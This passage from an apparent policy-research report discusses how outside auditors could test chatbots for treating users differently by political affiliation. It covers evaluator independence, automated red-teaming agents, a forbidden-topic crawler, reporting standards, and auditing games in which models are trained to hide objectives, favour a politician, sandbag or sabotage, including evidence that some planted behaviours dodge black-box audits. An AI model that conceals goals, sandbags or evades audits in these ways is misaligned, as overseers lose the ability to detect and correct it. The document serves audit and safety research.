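The scopes described above concern models that deceive their developers, escape monitoring or speed up AI research, and none mentions whether a model treats users differently because of their politics. OpenAI lists similar risks for its earlier outside testing of GPT-5, namely autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory biology and cyberattacks. Transluce's review of tests for manipulation comes closest to covering political differences in treatment, but a model can give Republicans and Democrats different answers without manipulating either.

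METR is free to set priorities at OpenAI, but only for a single training run, which does little to help auditors study the product that voters use. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The evaluators with the most access inside these companies are therefore studying other problems, while researchers who study politically conditioned behaviour mostly work from outside.

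A political audit would not need everything these evaluators are asking for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses dangerous behaviour that arises while the company is training it or using it internally. Unequal treatment of voters mostly matters once the product is public, so Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal models would hinder a political auditor little. Access to the released product's system prompts, filters and memory system would help, as would permission to switch each one off and repeat a paired comparison.

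### Who pays, who chooses the questions and who can end the audit

An auditor that depends on a company for money has a reason to please it. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

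Auditors that refuse payment have to find the money elsewhere. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months in 2026, which few university teams that study political bias could match. If companies grant inside access only to organisations that can support themselves, the evaluators will tend to be those whose donors care about catastrophic risks.

Auditors can depend on developers for more than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff to act as a check on the company, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that financial auditors would have to withdraw over some relationships of this kind.

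METR has some leverage, because ending such a public arrangement would embarrass Anthropic. But an evaluator that wants the company to invite it back may soften its findings without being asked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers could not use a statement like that, which covers only what the companies removed, to find out whether an evaluator had held something back.

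METR still counts as independent at Anthropic if the test is who controls the conclusions, because Anthropic cannot block or rewrite its findings. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides what they can see and keeps one category of results unpublished. An uninvited team such as Princeton's chooses its own questions, publishes whatever it finds and risks little beyond losing its accounts, but it has no inside access. A company could combine these strengths by letting an embedded evaluator trace the cause of a gap that outsiders had already found and published.

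The auditor's own politics also matter, mainly because they can influence what gets tested. A conservative auditor might look for refusals to argue against abortion, while a liberal one might look for excuses made for climate sceptics. Both could report accurate results and still leave readers with opposite impressions of the same chatbot. The wording of the cues can also introduce bias unintentionally, for instance if one side's script is more heated than the other's, as in Timoneda's abortion conversations.

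Recruiting auditors with no political views is unrealistic, so it would be more practical to have people from different parties write the requests and cues together and agree on the scoring rules before anyone sees an answer. Publishing the requests, cues, scoring rules and raw answers would let critics rescore the answers or add topics the auditors left out. An access agreement for a political audit should therefore bar the company from redacting the requests, cues or answers.

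## Searching for political triggers nobody has guessed

A paired comparison tests only the cues its designers thought of. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor who compared its answers to Republicans and Democrats would find nothing wrong, no matter how many answers they collected. Similarly, CrowdStrike could find DeepSeek-R1's reaction to Tibet and Falun Gong only because both were on its list of cues to test.

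Political triggers are hard to list because almost anything can hint at someone's politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* found that models guessed people's politics better from forum categories whose users also took part in political discussions. A hobby could therefore act as a cue that auditors would not recognise as political.

In red teaming, testers search for failures by choosing each question based on the last answer. They can find cues that no fixed list contains, but these findings are leads that still need a proper test.

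### People and agents who vary the questions

A red team needs people from different political traditions, partly because a model may answer each of them differently. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, the models' answers changed sharply. A team whose members all write like progressives could work for weeks without seeing the answers conservatives get. Insiders also know the language that identifies members of their group, such as the names gun owners use for types of rifle or the objections trade unionists raise to "right to work" laws.

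It makes sense for testers to work alone at first, so that one person's early discovery doesn't steer the others, and to record every request, including those that found nothing. A tester from another political tradition can then try the politically opposite version of each request that found something. The case for politically mixed teams rests on this reasoning, since no published study appears to have compared them with uniform ones.

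Automated agents can try far more combinations than people can. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri, a leading tool of this kind, which uses three models. The auditor invents a scenario and plays the user, the target responds, and the judge grades the conversation. For a political search, one starting instruction might describe a rural churchgoer who chats about home repairs and then asks for a comparison of two tax plans. The auditor could then change the church, the region or the repairs, one at a time.

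These agents' findings can depend on the material they start with, so the share of their conversations that reveal a problem is not an estimate of how often real users encounter it.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specialised search for topics that a model refuses to discuss. The crawler starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and writes the opening of the model's reply, so that the model continues with a list of forbidden topics. It then has the model write six requests about each new topic, and counts the topic as refused if at least half of them fail. The crawler uses each refused topic to search for more.

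On Tulu 3 8B, a model with public training data, the crawler found 83% of 36 known topics within 1,000 prompts. Asking the model for a list found 77% with fewer prompts. The crawler's advantage was larger on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found many topics sensitive to China's government and asking directly found none.

Perplexity retrained a version of R1 to remove Chinese censorship, tested it with a fixed set of questions, and found no remaining censorship. Using an open-ended search, Rager and colleagues found that a compressed version still refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the uncompressed version refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been running the compressed version, and the company fixed the problem in April 2025.

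The crawler looks for topics that a model refuses to discuss no matter who asks. To find politically conditioned refusals, an auditor would have to repeat the search with different identity cues and compare the lists of refused topics. The crawler also needs an API that lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply, which most popular APIs did not offer in 2025.

### Checking a find on fresh prompts

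A wide search will find some striking patterns by chance. Suppose a model refuses 20% of requests whatever the user mentions, and an agent tries 500 contexts with ten requests each. The chance of six or more refusals in a given context is about 0.6%, so about three of the 500 will look like triggers even though none of them is.

The remedy is to use the first set of answers only to choose what to test next:

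1. Write new requests on the same subject, without copying the wording that produced the find.
2. Send them with the suspected trigger, with a similar harmless phrase and with no cue, many times each.
3. Estimate the effect from the new answers alone, and correct for the number of suspected triggers in this second round.
4. Report how many contexts the search covered and how many finds failed the second test.

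The harmless phrase matters because a model without any trigger can appear to have one. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. When Petri was told exactly what to look for, it drew loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of 20 conversations, but it drew similar behaviour from the same model before that training in 70%. Swapping in other politicians gave a clearer result in a separate test of a larger model, where loyal behaviour appeared 18% of the time for the politician the model was trained to favour and 4–8% of the time for four others.

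### What inside access adds

Casper and colleagues suggest training classifiers, known as probes, on a model's activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. Probes may also be able to read politics, since *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites evidence that political perspective lies along roughly straight directions in activation space.

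An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model has built a representation of its user, though. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined the 2024 probes, which were 94–98% accurate when the prompt asked the model about the user. Classifiers given only the words in the users' messages were 91–98% accurate. The probes may have been relying on the same wording.

This matters less if the auditor uses a probe only to generate leads. The auditor could run a political probe over thousands of ordinary messages, pick out the apparently non-political ones that score as strongly conservative or liberal, and use them as cues in a paired comparison. If the probe is wrong, the comparison will show no difference, and the auditor will have lost only some time.

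Auditors can find a trigger in training data without setting it off. Lamerton and Roger took random samples of 100 training conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven that received the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three that received the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, and the planted conversations encouraged extreme actions, which made them easy to notice. Ordinary preference data might produce unequal treatment through thousands of slightly more agreeable answers, none of which would look suspicious alone. An auditor would have to search for a pattern across them, for example by checking whether raters rewarded agreement more often when the user sounded liberal.

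A third method compares the model before and after a stage of training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* for 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They measured how the training had changed the models' activations on unrelated web text and gave the results to an investigating agent. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without this information did so for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts.

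Auditors can also compare the two versions' answers. If the earlier version treats Republicans and Democrats alike and the later one does not, something that changed between the versions caused the difference. This comparison requires the developer to keep the earlier version and let auditors query it, and an access contract would have to specify both.

### How well these methods find planted behaviours

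To measure how well a search method works, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. In an auditing game, one group trains a behaviour into a model and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues introduced this approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model exploited flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training, and did not disclose this. According to Anthropic, three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

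People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the game with AI agents. A single agent succeeded only 13% of the time and tended to fix on an early theory. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The keys to winning were interpretability tools, which help people make sense of activations, and a search engine for the training data, neither of which black-box auditors would have had. Anthropic warns that it had also used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may be too high.

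*AuditBench* is a broader test, with 14 behaviours planted in four differently trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B each, making 56 models. Three of the behaviours are especially relevant to political audits:

- a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions
- scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws
- the unbroken praise for Anthropic's researchers, which is not about party politics but does depend on who the user is

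An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and results from Petri's standard tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation and the model's continuations of many varied texts | 58.0% |
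| Conversation and many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many replies that the tool had begun for the model | 51.6% |
| Conversation and activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote a large and varied batch of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than conversation. Petri's standard tests mostly concern sabotage, so its low score is weak evidence of how it would do with political instructions.

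Having the model write the user's messages worked particularly well for exposing its special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare employees of different AI companies. The agent found the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the behaviour through ordinary conversation, and none of the interpretability tools helped. An auditor looking for political triggers could search thousands of such messages for parties, places or religions that appear surprisingly often.

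Ordinary conversation revealed scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 attempts on one version. A tool that describes activations in words raised this to 14, and two of the black-box tools reached 15. The loyalty to Russia was harder to find by ordinary means, and Sheshadri and colleagues' online summary of the benchmark lists it among the behaviours that conversation often failed to bring out.

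Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made little difference or lowered it on the others. This conflicts less with the Marks game results than it seems to, because the *AuditBench* agent had no tool for searching training data. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

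The loyalty to a politician that Lamerton and Roger planted was much harder to detect. Five kinds of fixed black-box test found it only when the auditors already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best result was 17%. Each figure rests on only 30 outputs, and about a fifth of the time, 30 outputs would contain no example of a behaviour with a 5% rate of appearance.

Searches can also produce false positives. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game in which a human team had to pick out the models that deliberately underperformed on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an online account of the game, reports that the team classified one model in five correctly using black-box methods and probes, and two in five once it could also train the models. It also reports that, in the first round, the team was over 90% confident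 that each of the three benign models was sandbagging. Results were better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), where a person working with an agent identified three models that sabotaged Anthropic and cleared two that did not, although the three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

### From planted behaviours to ordinary training

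Planted behaviours may be unrealistically easy to find by examining a model's internals. Minder and colleagues found that the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no readable traces, unlike the narrow training that researchers use to plant a behaviour. The 91% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well auditors would find a political gap that emerged from millions of varied preference ratings.

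From the outside, ordinary accommodation may instead be easier to detect than the behaviour of *AuditBench* models, which are trained not to confess. There is no particular reason to expect a chatbot that learned to agree with its users to conceal it. Timoneda needed no special tools to find that GPT-5.5 adapted its position on abortion. Ordinary accommodation is often obvious once somebody runs two contrasting conversations, but it is hard to think of the right pair.

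In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied censorship that developers had trained into two Chinese Qwen3 models, rather than planted behaviours. They asked the models 90 questions on censored subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. Showing a model examples of truthful answers, or having it continue plain text outside the chat format, reliably made its answers more truthful. The best techniques also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and a much larger Qwen model, though none removed every false answer.

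This is good evidence that some black-box techniques work on political behaviour that a developer trained into a real product. But Casademunt and colleagues knew which subjects to ask about, so they did not test whether an auditor could discover them. The Perplexity case comes closer to testing discovery, although its search also covered refusals that applied to every user. Success rates from auditing games help auditors choose between tools, but auditors can't use them to estimate what share of natural political triggers a search will find.

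### What a failed search can show

Suppose a trigger appears in a share p of the requests people send, and the model misbehaves obviously whenever it appears. The chance that n randomly chosen requests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, p has to be at least about 3/n.

| Random requests tested | Rarest trigger the test would meet 95% of the time | Chance of missing a trigger in 1 request in 10,000 |
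|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,338 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,381 | less than 0.01% |

A trigger that rare could still matter. If a chatbot received 10 million political requests a day, it would affect 1,000 of them.

The table is also optimistic because it assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour the first time it appears. If a trigger appeared in one request in 10,000 and worked only one time in five, 10,000 random requests would miss it 82% of the time. A quality gap is even harder to detect, because one insecure program doesn't prove that a gap exists. At the same trigger frequency, it would take nearly 11 million random requests to collect the roughly 1,090 triggered programs needed to detect a 5-point rise in vulnerable code.

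Targeted searching can be much quicker, but a list of likely triggers soon becomes long. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible politician in every plausible circumstance, but they consider an exhaustive version prohibitively expensive. With 200 politicians, 100 circumstances and 20 conversations per combination, the auditor would need 400,000 conversations and would still learn nothing about politicians not on the list. A targeted search also doesn't support a statement about typical use, whereas a random sample does. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) likewise cautions that its game can't provide quantitative guarantees.

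Success rates on planted behaviours give a rough idea of how much a failed search should change an auditor's mind. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a political trigger. If the search would find such a trigger 35.5% of the time, as conversation alone did in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability to

(0.20 × 0.645)/(0.20 × 0.645 + 0.80) ≈ 14%.

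It falls to about 10% with the best tool's 58%. Both figures hold only if natural triggers are as easy to find as planted ones and the model did not recognise the test.

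## What counts as equal treatment and what an audit report must show

An audit can find that a chatbot answers Republicans and Democrats differently, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is unfair. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat ask about the death penalty and both get an accurate answer, but one answer opens with the families of murder victims and the other with people who were wrongly convicted. Some readers would call this good communication, and others would call it pandering. Measurement can't settle their disagreement because it is about what equal treatment means.

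### Five standards applied to two questions

The table applies five standards to a question whose answer depends on values, "Should the United States keep the death penalty?", and to one that the evidence has settled, "Do vaccines cause autism?"

| Standard | Death penalty | Vaccines and autism |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers for every user | Any position passes if everyone gets it | Any answer passes if everyone gets it, even a false one |
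| Equal quality and willingness | Supporters and opponents may get different arguments, but equally good ones | Everyone gets an equally accurate answer, but the explanation may address their own worry |
| Mirrored treatment of opposing requests | Essays for keeping and abolishing it are equally strong | An essay blaming vaccines is as strong as one defending them |
| Accuracy, whatever its political effect | Settles some facts, but not whether to keep it | "No" |
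| Balance as judged by users | People from both parties see no slant | Depends on whether people see "no" as partisan |

Requiring identical answers is the simplest standard to test because it fits the definition of politically conditioned behaviour most closely. But a chatbot that told every user the death penalty should be abolished would pass. The standard also forbids harmless adaptation, such as explaining the vaccine evidence differently to a parent who worries about mercury and one who worries about the number of injections.

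A standard of equal quality and willingness allows that adaptation, but it would also allow a chatbot to recommend keeping the death penalty to its supporters and abolishing it to its opponents, as long as both answers were equally well argued. An auditor can prevent this by requiring the facts and any recommendation to stay the same for every user, while letting the examples and their order vary.

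Mirrored treatment compares requests instead of users. If x₁ and x₂ ask for opposing essays and Q is the quality of the result, the standard requires

Q(x₁) = Q(x₂).

A model can meet this standard and still behave in a politically conditioned way. It might write equally strong essays for and against the death penalty for any user who asks, then tell each user that it shares their view. The standard also works badly for settled facts, because it would require the model to make a false case as persuasive as a true one.

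An accuracy standard can't settle value questions, such as whether the state should execute murderers, while a standard of balance judged by users may penalise true statements that people see as partisan. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives an example of balance taken too far. Asked in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more, Google's Gemini replied that both were bad and that people should decide for themselves.

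The most defensible approach is probably to choose the standard by the type of question. Every user should get the same accurate conclusion on settled facts. On questions of value, the help should be equally good and equally available to every user, with the same recommendation or none. Many questions mix facts and values, but an auditor can often split them, judging answers to "Who pays for a tariff?" on accuracy and answers to "Should the United States raise tariffs?" on balance. People will still dispute which facts are settled, and Hall considers that line enormously difficult to draw. The auditor should therefore sort the questions before seeing any answers and publish how they were sorted.

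### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's stated aim is objectivity. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published that October, describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". On border policy, the neutral prompt asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, on five kinds of bias:

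- **User invalidation**: dismissing the user's view, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation**: amplifying the political stance in the prompt.
- **Personal political expression**: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage**: emphasising one side when the user has not asked for a one-sided answer.
- **Political refusals**: declining to engage without a valid reason.

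The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses about recipes and homework. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

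Anthropic aims for even-handedness, and its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

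GPT-5's lower score is weak evidence that it was less even-handed than Claude in everyday use. Anthropic tested its own models with the system prompt from its app, which includes instructions on political balance, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

GPT-5 graded some of the same pairs and agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar test, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that some of the disagreements between the two models were about what counts as even-handed. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, while Claude marked it as uneven.

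Neither company's test varies the user's identity while holding the request fixed. OpenAI's charged prompts reveal the user's politics but also change the request, so either the politics or the request could explain a difference in the answers. Scoring each answer by itself can also miss unequal treatment, because answers to Republicans and Democrats can differ systematically even when each one looks objective.

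The companies also disagree with outside auditors about which behaviour is good. Timoneda counts neutral summaries as refusals, so Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate on abortion was 92%. Anthropic counts a refusal only when the model declines to help, and it trains Claude to give balanced information instead of opinions. It recorded refusal rates of 3–5% for two earlier Claude models on its own requests. GPT-5.5 usually took a position on abortion. OpenAI's test would probably penalise this as personal political expression, even though Timoneda's users had pressed the model for its position.

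Anthropic was still testing for political even-handedness in June 2026, when it published a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) with a section on the subject. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable update since October 2025. Metaxa and Engler quote Meta's goal that its Llama models should be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. They also note that Google first restricted what Gemini would say about the 2024 elections and later moved towards presenting both sides.

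### Letting the public judge

Hall calls the companies' studies serious and methodologically thoughtful, but objects that both rely on the companies' own models to determine what counts as biased. A model may not detect biases it learned in training, and Hall reports that models' ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Even if the ratings were accurate, the public would have little reason to trust them.

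Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked the public to judge slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to Americans without saying which model had written them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared answers head to head and made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each.

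Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which people saw as the most neutral. The ranking changed in a later round in late summer 2025, when Hall found that people rated Grok as the most left-leaning.

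The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. People then saw less bias in the answers, rated them as better and trusted them more. But these answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, so a more cautious tone may explain part of the improvement.

An important strength of this design is that people from both parties rate the same answers. If people rated only their own chatbot's answers, a chatbot that flattered everyone might seem balanced to all its users. To test for politically conditioned behaviour, an auditor could adapt this method by collecting the answers given to Republican and Democratic users, then having people from both parties rate both sets without knowing who had received which. Hall and his colleagues started with models' default answers and left personalisation for later work.

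Auditors can also measure balance against party platforms. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of just over 148,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral, then compared it with the parties' positions in that autumn's election campaign. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. This method doesn't depend on anyone's impression of slant, but the centre shifts when parties change their positions and differs between countries, so an answer near the middle in Sweden could look left-wing in the United States.

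### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, the Washington Post put the questions from the American study to six models (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The Post used APIs with personalisation off and limited answers to 30 words. It also asked each question five times and had a small OpenAI model classify the answers. The model's classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

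The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya, marketed as conservative | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its findings. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude usually has more room for context. The criticism is fair because a 30-word limit barely leaves room for one argument on each side. The limit probably made the answers more one-sided, but it doesn't explain why they were one-sided in the same direction. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments once. Gemini also included both sides in 93% of its answers.

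Even without the word limit, the scoring would count a model as balanced if it mentioned both sides and then recommended the left-wing policy every time. The test is therefore reasonable evidence of which arguments these models use when they have to be brief, but weaker evidence of how balanced their ordinary answers are. Because the models had no information about the user, the test provides no evidence about whether they treat Republican and Democratic users differently.

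### When an accurate answer counts as biased

Scores like these can penalise a model for giving a correct answer. The Decoder points out that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. It seems odd to treat Gemini's answer as fair and the other models' answers as signs of left-wing bias, especially since many conservatives also oppose wars of conquest.

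Metaxa and Engler argue more broadly that neutrality can conflict with truth. They cite research in which training models to be truthful also made them lean left, and other research suggesting that misinformation is more common in right-aligned political discussion. If both findings hold, a model that always took a position midway between the parties would sometimes have to misstate the evidence.

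Hall replies that the user-judged study asked about contentious topics with no clear right answer. People who agree on every fact about the death penalty can still disagree about whether to keep it. Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in most models, so the results don't simply reflect Republicans' dislike of inconvenient facts.

This reply works well for the death penalty, where a one-sided answer leaves something out, but less well for questions on which the evidence favours one side. The Democrats' ratings don't fully settle the matter either, because a Democrat can recognise that a true statement helps Democrats and rate it as left-leaning. Hall accepts that the two standards can diverge, telling Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. The researchers plan to test questions with clear factual answers. If people also rate plain, accurate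 answers to those questions as slanted, user ratings can't serve as a test of fairness on factual topics.

Until then, an auditor can report separate results for questions of fact and questions of value. Some critics reject balance even on questions of value, arguing that presenting two sides as equal tends to favour the status quo. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that neutrality is only one value among several and that she worries more about possible harm to vulnerable people. Someone who holds that view can still use a report that separates the auditor's measurements from the standard the auditor applied.

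### What a report has to contain

Readers can separate the two only if the report gives enough detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), calls for reports to include at least the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. Audits of politically conditioned behaviour need to be more specific.

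| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and margin | The definition of equal treatment and the largest difference that counts as negligible | Readers can reject the standard and still use the measurements |
| System and date | Model version, dates, app or API, system prompt, memory and search settings | Apps and APIs can give different answers, and models change without notice |
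| Requests and cues | Full wording, number of repeats, no-cue baseline and non-political control | The choice of cue can reverse a result |
| Refusals | The definition and the rate for each group of users | Timoneda and Anthropic would classify the same answer differently |
| Scoring | The judge's version and instructions, and its error rates for each identity cue | Uneven errors can create a false gap |
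| Results | Every comparison, with its uncertainty | A single striking figure may be a lucky pick |
| Funding and ties | Payments, free access, and links to developers or political groups | Readers can look for the influence of an interested party |
| Plan | A copy registered before testing, and any departures from it | Readers can tell a prediction from a pattern noticed afterwards |

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan with a public registry before collecting data. It matters in this field because an auditor can choose from so many topics, cues and scoring rules that some combination will probably produce a gap. The auditor can still report useful discoveries that weren't in the plan, as long as they are labelled as unplanned, as Timoneda did.

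A finding that met these requirements might read: "From 3 to 9 March, in the app with memory on, the chatbot refused 14% of 900 requests from self-described Republicans and 9% of 900 identical requests from self-described Democrats. The difference was 5 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 8). We had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 3 points as negligible." This would be good evidence of unequal refusals, but the true gap might still be small enough for the auditor to consider it negligible.

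Reports also need a way to record mistakes. Anthropic added a dated note when it corrected the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%.

### Which questions to publish and which to keep secret

Publishing the questions lets critics find loaded wording. The Post's critics could object to the question about conquest only because they knew what it said. The Post also published its code. But developers can train models on published questions. ISED suggests withholding some, but warns that this substantially reduces the problem only if the proportion withheld is large, because developers can generate similar questions from the published ones.

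Secrecy costs more in a political audit than in a mathematics test, because people who dislike the result will suspect that the hidden questions favoured the other side. An auditor can reduce that suspicion in several ways:

1. Have people from different parties write and approve all the questions, then assign them to the public and secret sets at random.
2. Publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret set before testing. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the questions, but anyone can later use it to check that the auditor did not change them.
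3. Report results for both sets, so that readers can see whether the model does better on the public questions.
4. Publish the secret questions when they are retired, and replace them with new ones.

However, secret questions do not stay secret from the company being tested, because the auditor has to send them to the company's servers, which may keep a copy. An uninvited auditor should therefore treat a question as exposed after its first use. An invited auditor can ask for a contract that bars the company from training on the questions.

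The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a testing programme, AITE, that keeps its test data hidden from models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that process images as well as text, so it does not yet offer a hidden test for political audits.

### AVERI's proposals and NIST's guidance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed much broader rules for audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 to argue that companies should not "grade their own homework" (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. An audit report should disclose ties of this kind.

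In a paper led by AVERI, Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should expire when those conditions no longer apply. For a political audit, a new model version or a rewritten system prompt would be a sensible trigger for expiry.

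Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence they justify. They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At level 2, auditors use more non-public information and rely less on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues propose this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, such as sending testers' requests to a better-behaved model.

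Uninvited political audits don't fit this scale well. Princeton's field audit did not rely on OpenAI's claims, but it had no inside access. The proposals also concern safety and security, and their four risk categories are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Unequal treatment of Republicans and Democrats could count as unintended behaviour, but a company could meet its stated safety commitments without anyone testing for it.

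NIST's guidance is closer to the everyday work of testing models. In January 2026, NIST announced AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. This draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. A separate publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. It uses results from 22 AI models on three standard tests to show that mixed-effects models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

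A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), leaves more to the organisation doing the testing. It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around the organisation's own objectives, and is open for comment until October 6. An organisation could use it to design a test of political treatment, but would have to supply its own definition of fairness.

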